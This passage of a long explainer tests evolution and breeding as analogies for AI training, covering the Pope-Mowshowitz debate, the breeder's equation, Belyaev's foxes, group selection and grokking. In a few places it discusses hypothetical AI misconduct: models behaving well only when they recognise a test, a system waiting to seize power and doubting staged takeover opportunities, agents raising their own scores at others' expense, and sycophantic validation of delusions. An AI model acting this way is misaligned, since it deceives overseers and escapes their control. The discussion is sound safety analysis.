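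The weak conclusion is that a mismatch between training and goals is possible. One case is enough to establish that, and the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a more direct case than humans, so we can now draw the weak conclusion without biology. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion, that a mismatch is the expected result. A single case can't establish this without an argument that the cause of the mismatch in humans will also operate in training. Humans may also be unrepresentative, since the behaviour of most other animals still serves their reproduction fairly well. Defenders can reply that humans are the relevant case because they are intelligent enough to change their surroundings. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a character complains that she asked for empirical evidence about AI and got human evolution instead of results about gradient descent.

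Even if the strong conclusion is right, it is of limited use to a developer. It predicts that the model's goal will differ from the rewarded one, but not what the model's goal will be or which of two datasets would bring it closer to the goal the developer intended.

### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human abilities grew explosively within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time because of a cause that AI training lacks. His main target is the forecast that AI abilities will suddenly become much more general while the methods that kept AI systems in line with human intentions stop working. People who make this forecast often cite the growth in human abilities as evidence.

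*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes both evolution and neural network training as an outer algorithm that edits an inner one. When developers train a network to play Pac-Man, gradient descent edits the network, much as natural selection edits the brain in evolution. But the brain also learns throughout life, and selection never edits what it has learned. In this respect, genes are more like the settings of a training run than the weights of a trained model.

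Pope's objection starts from the difference in speed between learning in the brain and natural selection. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, but human culture preserved some of what people learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 passed to the next generation, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, which in Pope's view is enough to explain the explosion in human capabilities. Ordinary training discards no comparable amount of learning, because gradient descent directly updates weights that persist. Developers do search for good training settings, but Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4 as it used for the final run, let alone a billion times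 as much.

The same difference affects the argument about goals. Proponents of the analogy treat ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment, but people who grow up today have never lived on the savannah. They have the same kind of brain as their ancestors but learn from different experiences. Pope therefore sees two training runs on different data, rather than one trained system behaving differently out of distribution. A person who likes ice cream has usually eaten it and found it rewarding, as one would expect of a system that learns from reward.

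### Whether human history is still evidence

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. Anyone who learned this would presumably worry less about AI, so the actual history must be a reason to worry more, if only slightly.

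Probability theory supports the form of this argument. Let T be the hypothesis that optimisation processes have a general tendency to produce results like the human ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of T after the evidence = odds of T before × P(human history | T) / P(human history | not T)

Suppose T starts at a probability of 50%, and human history was certain to turn out as it did if T is true. If history had only a 10% chance of turning out this way without T, the probability of T rises to 91%. If it had a 90% chance, the probability rises only to 53%. In his rejoinder, posted in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Response*, Pope puts the chance of a sudden human take-off without any general tendency at close to 100%, because the loss of learning at death and the arrival of culture already explain it. On that estimate, the evidence barely changes the odds. He also considers Mowshowitz's alternative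 history close to impossible, which is consistent with his estimate.

Pope adds that the same cause can have different effects in two processes. One could assume, for example, that agents trained by reinforcement learning simply do what they were trained to do. That assumption is harmless for AI, but it implies that modern people will behave very differently from their ancestors, because human experiences change from one generation to the next. Human behaviour is therefore not evidence against the assumption, however similar brains and neural networks may be.

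Pope's estimate requires confidence in his account of prehistory, which other critics dispute. Animals pass on more than genes, through imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals before birth and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of monkey cortex respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which may help with imitation. If such channels existed long before humans, the loss of learning at death may not have been what held other species back. Culture might instead have mattered because it was a new search process, in which ideas competed and spread much faster than genes. In Pope's defence, these channels are far weaker than speech, and a dam passes on a changed stream but no instructions for building another. Still, the less certain his account is, the further the chance of human history without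 T falls below 100%, and the more that history counts as evidence.

Mowshowitz also finds little reassurance in separate training runs. If a system's goals depend on each run's data and conditions, and developers change both for every new model, good results with one model may not carry over to the next. Pope agrees that data and conditions determine the goals but sees no reason to use evolution to predict them.

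Another argument for the weak conclusion avoids Pope's objection. In this thought experiment, an engineer designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, including its learning rules and built-in rewards, to promote reproductive fitness. It would be sensible for her to reward sweet tastes and exploration, but she would be unlikely to foresee cola, open-world video games or people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The argument compares training with learning in a lifetime, so it doesn't depend on treating selection as gradient descent. But the engineer leaves her creation alone for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can test a model, find an unwanted goal and retrain. The comparison fits AI only to the extent that systems will act and learn for long periods without such correction.

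Pope's objection is strongest against forecasts of sudden progress, where he offers a specific mechanism and rough figures. It also removes much of the support that evolution gave to the strong conclusion about goals, but it doesn't show that trained models will have the goals their developers intended.

### What else the analogy predicts

If the analogy is a good guide to goals, one would expect it to predict other, more easily checked facts about training. There is some mathematical reason to expect this. Take a parent that has two offspring, each with small random mutations of variance σ² at every position in a simplified genome made of numbers. One offspring survives to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness. If the mutations are small enough, the average change per generation is

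(σ²/2) × gradient of log fitness

This has the same form as gradient descent with a learning rate of σ²/2, except that it increases fitness instead of reducing loss. The resemblance holds only on average. Choosing between two offspring supplies at most one bit of information per generation, so most of the change in any one generation is random, whereas gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight at every step. The simple model also leaves out sexual reproduction and the splitting of populations into species.

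In an online debate about Soares's essay, a defender of the analogy listed parallels that have nothing to do with doom:

- Species can adapt so closely to one niche that they do badly elsewhere, and models can overfit their training data.
- Species lose structures that a new environment makes useless, and networks trained on a second task often forget the first.
- Mutation rates and learning rates both have a broad range of good values, with worse results on either side.
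- Bacteria that resist antibiotics lose out to ordinary bacteria when no antibiotic is present. Networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them, generally perform worse on other inputs.

1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that such parallels are easy to find once the facts about training are known, so they are weak evidence of predictive power. 1a3orn also argued that anyone with a modest knowledge of deep learning can predict the same facts better without evolution. Overfitting is an example, since it also happens when one fits a polynomial to a few points. The comparison with antibiotic resistance is more specific, and someone could have used it to predict that robustness would involve a trade-off, but nobody in the debate cited anyone who had.

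Learning-rate schedules are a harder test of the analogy, because its defender tried to show that we could have predicted them from evolution. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and 1a3orn objected that evolution has no such schedule. The defender answered that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per DNA letter and longer generations, so the learning rate should fall if a network becomes more complex during training. The defender then asked whether a falling rate would still be best for a model whose complexity stayed the same.

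It would, as a model with a single weight w shows. Let the loss be w²/2, and let each measured gradient contain random noise with variance s², as it does when training uses small batches. If the expected value of w² is E before a step, then after the step it is

(1 − η)²E + η²s²

which is smallest when η = E / (E + s²). With E and s² both equal to 1 at the start, the best learning rates for successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The model has one weight throughout. The rate should fall because noise makes up more of each measured gradient as the weight approaches its target. Statisticians have known results of this kind since the 1950s. The evolutionary argument gives the right direction for the wrong reason, so it would mislead anyone who used it to decide when the rate should fall.

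Evolution also suggests other learning-rate schedules. One participant pointed out that raising the mutation rate can help a population escape from a local peak, where every small change reduces fitness. 1a3orn asked whether this meant that a learning rate that rises and falls should beat one that only falls, which did not seem to be true in practice. A proof shows that schedules with occasional long steps can beat a fixed step size, but it covers well-behaved problems with no local traps to escape. The analogy is compatible with a constant, a falling or a cyclical rate, so nobody could have used it to predict which one developers would settle on.

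One of the list's more tenuous items was punctuated equilibrium, the pattern in the fossil record of long periods with little change and short bursts of rapid change. The defender compared it to grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises suddenly long after it has fitted its training data. 1a3orn attributed the evolutionary bursts to changes in the environment, while many biologists instead emphasise rapid change in small, isolated populations. Neither explanation applies to grokking, which occurs in a single network while the training data stay the same. A forecaster guided by punctuated equilibrium might have expected sudden changes when the data changed, but would have had no reason to expect grokking. The only remaining similarity is that the rate of change varies, as it does in almost any process.

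### Whether brains are a closer comparison

1a3orn thinks people who want an analogy for deep learning should look to the brain, because studying the brain has led to ideas that worked. The visual system inspired convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, inspired experience replay, in which an RL agent learns again from stored experiences. 1a3orn knew of no comparable success for evolution. The defender of the evolution analogy replied that this count is biased, because researchers can publish a new architecture but not a general fact about optimisation.

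Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that gradient descent is closer to evolution than to human learning. He notes that deep learning has separate phases for training and use, while human learning does not. Language models also need several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees, while people can pick up a skill from one explanation or a few examples. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding instead. Each comparison fits some features of training well and others poorly, so choosing between them requires knowing which feature matters for the forecast.

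### Long computations are cheap for genes and expensive for networks

Evolution and training have sharply different inductive biases. Both tend to favour simple solutions, but simplicity means something different in each. A mutation changes a small piece of DNA, and its effects then unfold through protein folding, the growth of a brain and years of experience. None of this computation takes up space in the genome. 1a3orn gives the example of a mutation that leads to ten million serial operations, which must happen one after another. Selection does not act against these operations as long as they use little energy.

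Space in the genome is scarce. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. Natural selection therefore strongly favours short instructions that do a lot when they run.

A network of fixed depth can store a vast number of patterns but can perform few serial steps in one pass. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome. It has 126 layers with about four serial operations in each, so it can perform only about 500 serial steps for each token, or piece of text, that it produces, although it does billions of operations in parallel. A procedure that needs 600 serial steps doesn't fit into one pass, however short its description.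 Yudkowsky and Soares offer what they call a wild guess that Llama consists mostly of shallow memorised patterns that overlap and interact, along with some deeper structures.

A general search procedure has a short description and a long running time, so it suits a genome much better than a single pass through a network. People who reason from the evolution of the brain therefore tend to overestimate how readily training builds inner optimisers, and 1a3orn considers looking for them mostly misguided. This is the compute objection to inner search, applied to the evidence from evolution. But the chess and Sokoban networks show that a network's limited depth doesn't rule out look-ahead or planning.

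Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a small genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is useful, and that genes for real friendliness were a simple way to make people seem friendly. A model trained by gradient descent can store so many conversational patterns that it could produce friendly text without being friendly. They admit that biologists haven't settled how friendship evolved. They also claim that gradient descent would give different results from natural selection even in the same environment, which counts against their own analogy between evolution and training. If the optimiser matters that much for friendship, it may matter as much for the mismatch between goals and fitness. They could reply that many unintended goals fit the same training data, but that argument doesn't depend on evolution.

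The difference in serial depth is smaller for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so at 500 steps per token, a chain of 20,000 tokens allows ten million serial operations, as in 1a3orn's example. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, the limit applies to pretraining but not to what models can do afterwards. RL on such chains can reward long-running procedures, as natural selection did.

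## What selective breeding can and cannot predict about training

In selective breeding, people decide which animals or plants reproduce. Breeders have long relied on predictions that are often roughly right about how far a trait will move in the next generation, although nobody can work out from an animal's genes how its body will develop. Some writers on AI think training is more like breeding than natural selection, because developers, like breeders, choose what to reward.

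### The breeder's equation

The main forecasting tool is the breeder's equation, which Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, calls a cornerstone of quantitative genetics:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the herd's. R, the response, is how far their offspring's average lies above the herd's. The heritability, h², is a number between 0 and 1. If a herd averages 100 on an index of milk yield, the chosen parents average 120, and the heritability is 0.3, then S is 20, R = h²S = 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the breeder should expect the offspring to average 106. The other 14 points of the parents' advantage came from things they don't reliably pass on, such as better feed, luck and combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up.

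Heritability is the additive genetic variance divided by the total variance of the trait, where "additive" refers to gene effects that add together. Breeders measure it by comparing relatives, or by running a round of selection and dividing the response R by the selection differential S, rather than deriving it from the genes. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* describes the second method in Arabidopsis, a small plant, over ten generations. The researchers plotted the accumulated response against the accumulated selection differential and took the slope as the heritability. Because this slope is fitted to past generations, it predicts the next generation's response only if we assume that generation will respond as the earlier ones did.

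That assumption can fail even when the genes stay the same. As *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* explains, heritability is a statistic of one trait in one population at one time, not a fixed property of a species. Suppose the herd's total variance is 400 and 120 of that is additive, which gives the heritability of 0.3. If the farmer then feeds all the animals identically and the remaining variance falls from 280 to 120, the heritability rises to 0.5. Parents 20 points above average would now have offspring 10 points above average instead of 6. For this reason, *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of bur oaks, calculates a separate response for each population in each test garden.

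The equation also relies on assumptions about inheritance. Houchmandzadeh points out that it depends strongly on a bell-curve distribution of the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe directly. It also goes wrong under dominance, when one version of a gene masks another. *Quantitative Genetics of Genomic Imprinting* shows that in a simple case of dominance the true response is always smaller than predicted. Selection also uses up some of the variation it acts on, so a breeder can trust the forecast for the next generation much more than the forecast for the twentieth.

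### Traits that move without selection

Selection for one trait often changes others. A single gene may affect several traits, and genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together. If a breeder selects for trait X, the expected change in trait Y, called the correlated response, is

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

Here i is the selection differential for X divided by the standard deviation of X (a measure of its spread), h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. In the herd above, the standard deviation of milk yield is 20, so i = 1. Suppose that fertility averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, also has a heritability of 0.3, and has a genetic correlation of −0.5 with yield. The correlated response is 1 × 0.3 × (−0.5) × 10 = −1.5. Average fertility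 falls from 50 to 48.5 in one generation, although the breeder did not consider fertility when choosing parents.

This formula needs more measurements than the breeder's equation, and genetic correlations are hard to estimate. By the early 1970s geneticists were warning that forecasts of correlated responses would probably be much poorer than forecasts of direct ones unless breeders re-estimated the genetic quantities every generation. Breeders also can't use the formula to forecast changes in a trait nobody has thought to measure. A breeder who knows only the sign of r can still make the weakest grade of partial prediction, which is the direction of the change.

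### The Russian farm foxes

The best-known test of what else changes when people select for behaviour began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev knew that many domesticated species have floppy ears, curly tails, patchy coats, low levels of stress hormones and long breeding seasons, traits now called the domestication syndrome. He suspected that all these traits were genetically linked to tameness (Dugatkin, 2018, *The silver fox domestication experiment*). If so, selecting foxes for tameness alone should produce the rest. He could not say what the link was, so he predicted the direction in which each trait would change but not by how much.

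*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes a breeding experiment that started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters offered each pup food and tried to stroke it, repeated the test monthly, and scored the animal at seven or eight months. In the years before the paper was published, they bred from at most 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change in tameness would come from selection.

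The direct response was large. By the sixth generation some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team had to add a new top class to its scale, the "domesticated elite". This class made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations.

These figures allow a crude check of the breeder's equation. Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes respond to people. If the parents are the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females, they average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Taking 0.35 as the heritability, the equation predicts that tameness will rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 6 in ten generations. But if tameness follows a bell curve with a constant spread, the rise in the elite share from 18% to 35% corresponds to a shift of only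 about 0.5 standard deviations in ten generations. The equation gets the direction right but overstates the size of the change roughly tenfold.

The gap has several possible causes. Selection may have been weaker in those years, and it may have used up much of the useful variation. The 35% may include genetic effects that offspring don't reliably inherit. The team also brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, which would have slowed progress. Changes like these make a measured heritability go out of date.

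Some of the expected side effects also appeared. After 12 generations, resting levels of stress hormones were just over half those of a control group, and they later halved again. Changes in coat colour appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails, but most of the new physical traits stayed rare. The foxes matured about a month earlier than usual. Trut's group had also expected them to breed twice a year, like dogs. A few vixens mated twice in a year, but in 40 years no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood.

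### The dispute over the domestication syndrome

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the founders of Belyaev's experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. Dugatkin describes the founders as effectively wild, but the farmers had deliberately selected for white markings, and photographs from the 1920s show a fur farmer holding a calm fox in his arms. Most of the traits credited to Belyaev's selection had therefore appeared before it began.

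Lord and colleagues also compared how common each trait was in selected and unselected foxes. The published rates were 12% in selected foxes and 1% in unselected foxes for white patches, 9% and 1% for curled tails, and 0.23% and 0.17% for ears that stay floppy beyond three weeks. If the same genes were responsible for tameness and these traits, the tamer foxes within the selected population should be more likely to have them, but Lord and colleagues found no data showing this.

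Even the larger differences are hard to interpret. In a small breeding population, the frequency of a gene can change a lot by chance, a process called genetic drift. Lord and colleagues argue that drift alone could explain the differences between the two fox populations. Comparing one selected line with one unselected line is like comparing two training methods with a single random seed each. Breeding several independent lines for tameness would have shown which side effects recur.

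Other researchers have defended the syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but objects that Lord and colleagues set criteria too strict for traits that nearly all domesticated animals share. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises another reply, that signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes can't be evidence that it doesn't exist. Trut also disputed the critique in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, though she accepted that some fur-farm foxes, under 10%, had shown little fear or aggression.

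The best way to check for drift is to repeat the experiment. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a later experiment in which selecting wild-caught rats for tameness again changed their physiology and brain chemistry. But those changes may be part of what makes an animal tame, so they are weaker evidence that tameness is linked to ears or coats. According to Lord and colleagues, white spotting was not inherited together with reduced fear in the rats.

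Belyaev thus predicted the effect on tameness itself well, but he predicted side effects well mainly for traits closely related to tameness, such as stress hormone levels. The less related a trait was to tameness, the less certain the effect of selection on it.

### Selecting groups of beetles and hens

The outcome of selection also depends on whether the breeder scores individuals or groups. For a long time most biologists expected selection among groups to be weak, because groups usually differ less than individuals do and are replaced more slowly. The mathematical models behind this view generally assumed that gene effects add up independently.

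In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) tested group selection on flour beetles. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each population, then founded the next set from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. The treatments diverged quickly, at times differing from the controls by over 200%. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20.

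The control populations, in which Wade did not select among groups, shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in the same period. He attributed this to selection among individuals within each population. A beetle that eats others' eggs may leave more offspring while reducing the size of the group, and cannibalism was among the traits that differed between his treatments. Selecting for large populations prevented most of this decline, but the selected populations still ended somewhat below where they had started. Anyone who compared only their first and last counts would have concluded that the selection had failed.

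Laying hens injure and kill one another in shared cages, and William Muir used group selection to try to improve both their survival and their egg numbers. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that he housed each family of hens with the same father in a nine-bird cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on how it performed there. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens in single cages. Because the unselected hens did not share cages, differences between years could explain part of the fall, but hardly most of it.

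A small extension of the breeder's equation explains why the choice of unit matters. Give each hen a direct genetic effect on her own output and a social genetic effect on the output of each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, her genes then contribute

direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

to the cage's total. Suppose that an aggressive hen lays 2 extra eggs a month but costs each of her eight cage-mates half an egg. Her net contribution is 2 − 8 × 0.5 = −2. A breeder who picks the best individual layers will choose her, and the average will fall as her daughters fill the cages. A breeder who picks the best cages will reject her.

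The ordinary equation would predict a change in the wrong direction for this breeder, because its single heritability leaves out the social effect. Developers who train several AI agents together face a similar choice between rewarding each agent and rewarding the group. They can't predict the agents' behaviour from the hens, but the hen results are a reason to check whether an agent can raise its own score by lowering the others' scores.

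### Breeding for docility

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has used breeding to question how strongly human evolution suggests that alignment is difficult. His first point is that evolution involved no effort to keep human drives tied to reproduction in new circumstances. This resembles a developer using existing methods and doing nothing to prevent catastrophic failures out of distribution. Human history can therefore show that the problem exists, but not how hard it is for someone who is trying to solve it.

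A developer can instead train a model in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour, as they did in CoinRun when the coin was moved. Christiano would also include situations in which the model appears to be unobserved, and would use AI systems nearly as capable as the model to help guide its training. These measures could make a large difference, although nobody can list every substitute in advance.

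Christiano's second point is that he wants to train AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means that they accept correction and don't resist being changed or switched off. He thinks this is much closer to breeding an animal for docility than to breeding it to care about some complicated goal. He also thinks there is a reasonable chance that it would simply work, and that people could already breed docile superhumans with the basic methods they have.

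The foxes give this some support, because selecting with a simple behavioural test produced very friendly animals within a few decades. That success may have depended on the starting population, which already contained some fairly calm animals. Belyaev abandoned a similar experiment with river otters because few of them bred in captivity. If the comparison holds, fine-tuning should instil docility quickly when the pretrained model is already docile some of the time, and slowly when it almost never is. A developer can check how often it is by sampling the model's answers before fine-tuning.

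A 2026 essay extends the comparison to the environment. Breeders choose where their animals live as well as which ones reproduce, and developers likewise choose the text, the tasks and the rewards. The essay argues that the right test for dogs is therefore how well they behave in the homes people bred them for, and that they have turned out well by that standard. Few breeds often attack people unprompted, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. The essay applies the same reasoning to trained models and concludes that they are unlikely to want reward in the abstract.

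The essay describes another advantage of training over breeding, besides the greater precision of gradient descent. A dog's genome contains no description of what people want from a companion, whereas a language model can represent such ideas in detail. The essay concedes that a model may understand what its developers want without being motivated by it.

The essay's claim that developers have complete control over the reward is too strong. They can choose the scoring rule, but they don't always know which behaviour will score best. A breeder who selects the hens that lay the most eggs may also be selecting hens that bully the others. The essay itself mentions models that validate users' delusions because training also rewarded being pleasant to talk to.

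### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody has bred an animal more capable than its breeders. Dogs and foxes depend on people for food and shelter, and people can cage them or stop them from breeding. Trut reports that several foxes escaped from the farm and all eventually returned, but she thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild. So their return is weak evidence about what a tame animal would do if it no longer needed its keepers.

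Greater ability can also make the test less reliable. A fox pup doesn't know that its response to an outstretched hand will decide whether it breeds, so its behaviour in the test is a fair sample of its temperament. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well for that reason, as in deceptive alignment. Selection would then favour models that behave well in tests, whether or not they are docile elsewhere. Christiano proposes advancing in small steps, so that each new model has overseers only slightly less capable than itself, but this relies on the earlier overseers being trustworthy.

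Another objection, raised in online discussion of the evolution argument, is that a system's behaviour can become dangerous after training even if its drives stay the same. An assistant that answers questions has few ways to satisfy whatever drives it has acquired, but a system that can run laboratories, copy itself or overpower people has many more, and some of them may work better without human involvement. The 2026 essay itself gives the example of a superintelligent dog that might replace its owners with artificial ones who love and play with it more.

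Developers can't easily test for this. They could give a system power gradually, but the objector compares that to handing a rebellious general one battalion at a time, since he would wait to rebel until he had enough of them. They could stage a false opportunity to take over, but the system might not believe it. The objection is strongest for systems whose options will grow far beyond anything in their tests, and much weaker for a developer choosing between two datasets for a chatbot whose uses will resemble its tests. Quantitative genetics supports the same distinction, because a heritability measured in one environment doesn't guarantee the response to selection in another.

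### Measuring the response to training

Developers can also use the breeder's method without assuming that findings from breeding apply to models. In one common form of fine-tuning, they sample many answers from a model, keep the best ones and train the model on those. Suppose the model's answers average 50 on a scale of politeness and the kept answers average 60, so the selection differential, S, is 10. If the model averages 57 after training, the response, R, is 7 and the ratio R/S is 0.7. The developer can use that ratio to forecast the next round, much as a breeder uses a realised heritability.

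If the kept answers are also longer or more flattering on average, the model will probably shift the same way, a form of the spillover that researchers have measured in language models. A developer can look for such differences before training, which is easier than estimating a genetic correlation, but will find them only in the traits someone chose to score. The ratio also describes only one model, one set of prompts and one training method. There is no heredity to justify applying it to another model, so the developer would have to measure it again.

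## Grokking: a case where a partial account made testable predictions

In grokking, a network fits its training data, makes almost no progress on new examples for a very long time, and then learns to solve nearly all of them. A developer therefore can't rely on how a model responded to one round of training to predict how it will respond to the next. Researchers have a partial account of why grokking happens, and they used it to predict effects that nobody had reported before. The account is much less useful for predicting when a network will grok, which is what someone checking a model midway through training would most like to know.

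### A forgotten training run

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, grokking was discovered by accident when a researcher at OpenAI went on holiday and forgot to stop training a small network. The network became accurate on examples it had never seen. Its task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 11 + 2 = 1 modulo 12.

In one run from *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 possible equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show which numbers were large or close together. The network fitted the training equations in under 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million.

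The delay grew as the training data shrank. Power and colleagues measured this on a different task, combining rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on about 25–30% of the equations, each percentage point less raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so a cut of five points would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On some tasks, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the equations.

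### Inside a network that grokked

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network generalised after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), each of which was a single training step.

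It adds by rotation, like someone moving the hand of a clock, and it uses several clocks that run at different speeds. The network turns the numbers a and b into angles, combines the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over the speeds, or frequencies, k. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. A single clock with k = 1 would give scores of 1 and 0.998, which are hard to tell apart.

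Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except those five cut it by 70%. They then based two measures of progress on these deletions and applied them to earlier stages of the same run. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the clock algorithm develops. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

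The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what remained of the memorised solution. The internal change was gradual and began about 8,000 epochs before test loss fell.

However, Nanda and colleagues derived these measures in hindsight. The measures require the five key frequencies, which they took from the finished network, and other runs can settle on different frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no threshold for predicting when the network would grok. Some networks also learn other algorithms for the same task. Quanta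 Magazine reports that a team at MIT could interpret only about 40% of the algorithms it found in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

### What memorising and generalising cost

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out to explain why a network would change its solution after it already had every training answer right. Their explanation relies on weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, it amounts to a penalty on large weights:

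total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × sum of squared weights

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The square root of the sum is the parameter norm.

Prediction loss keeps falling even after the network gets every answer right, as the score of the right answer pulls further ahead of the others. Higher scores generally require larger weights, which the weight penalty discourages. Training therefore favours whichever circuit (a set of weights that carries out one way of solving the task) produces a given score with the smallest weight norm. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient.

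On this account, grokking needs three conditions. The network must be able to hold both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient but develop more slowly. The memorising circuit forms first and fits the training data. As the generalising circuit develops, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. Varma and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation that these conditions are enough. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell, and when both circuits developed at the same speed, there was no delay before test loss fell.

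A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store each new example. A rule that already gives the right answer for new examples needs no change, so its efficiency stays the same. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and above it the rule is more efficient.

Suppose that, for a given score, the generalising circuit needs a squared norm of 400, and the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 0.4 per training example. The two squared norms are equal at 1,000 examples. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the same.

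The cheapest solution may also be a mixture of the two circuits. In the simulation, a circuit's norm grew as its score to the power 1/1.2. If the squared norms add up, a little calculus gives the cheapest mixture:

generalising score / memorising score = (memorising cost / generalising cost)^1.5

where each cost is the squared norm that the circuit would need to produce the whole score alone.

| Training examples | Memorising cost | Generalising cost | Generalising circuit's share of the score |
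|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 400 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 74% |
| 4,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 89% |

On a training example, both circuits support the right answer, so the mixture doesn't affect accuracy. On a test example, the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer, and the network answers correctly only if the generalising circuit contributes more. In this illustration, the network would fail on test examples with 500 training examples, succeed with 2,000, and could do either with 1,000.

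If the norm had to grow more slowly than the square root of the score, relying on a single circuit would incur a smaller weight-decay penalty than using a mixture. Varma and colleagues didn't know whether this was true of real networks, so they could not predict what would happen near the critical size.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The account's first prediction was that, for a given score, networks that memorise need a larger norm as the dataset grows, while networks that generalise do not. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise. To obtain networks that only generalise, they used large datasets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the clock algorithm. The results matched the prediction, although networks with different random seeds varied a lot.

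The more surprising prediction was "ungrokking". If a network has grokked and then continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again. Test accuracy should then collapse, even though every remaining example still fits the rule. This differs from forgetting one task while learning another, because the network gets no new examples and only loses some old ones. The account also implied that the collapse would happen at a sharp threshold that does not depend on the strength of weight decay.

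The experiments supported this prediction. Varma and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 113 on all the pairs and then on subsets of different sizes. Test accuracy fell from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Networks also ungrokked on nine other tasks, and in most of them the threshold was again independent of weight decay.

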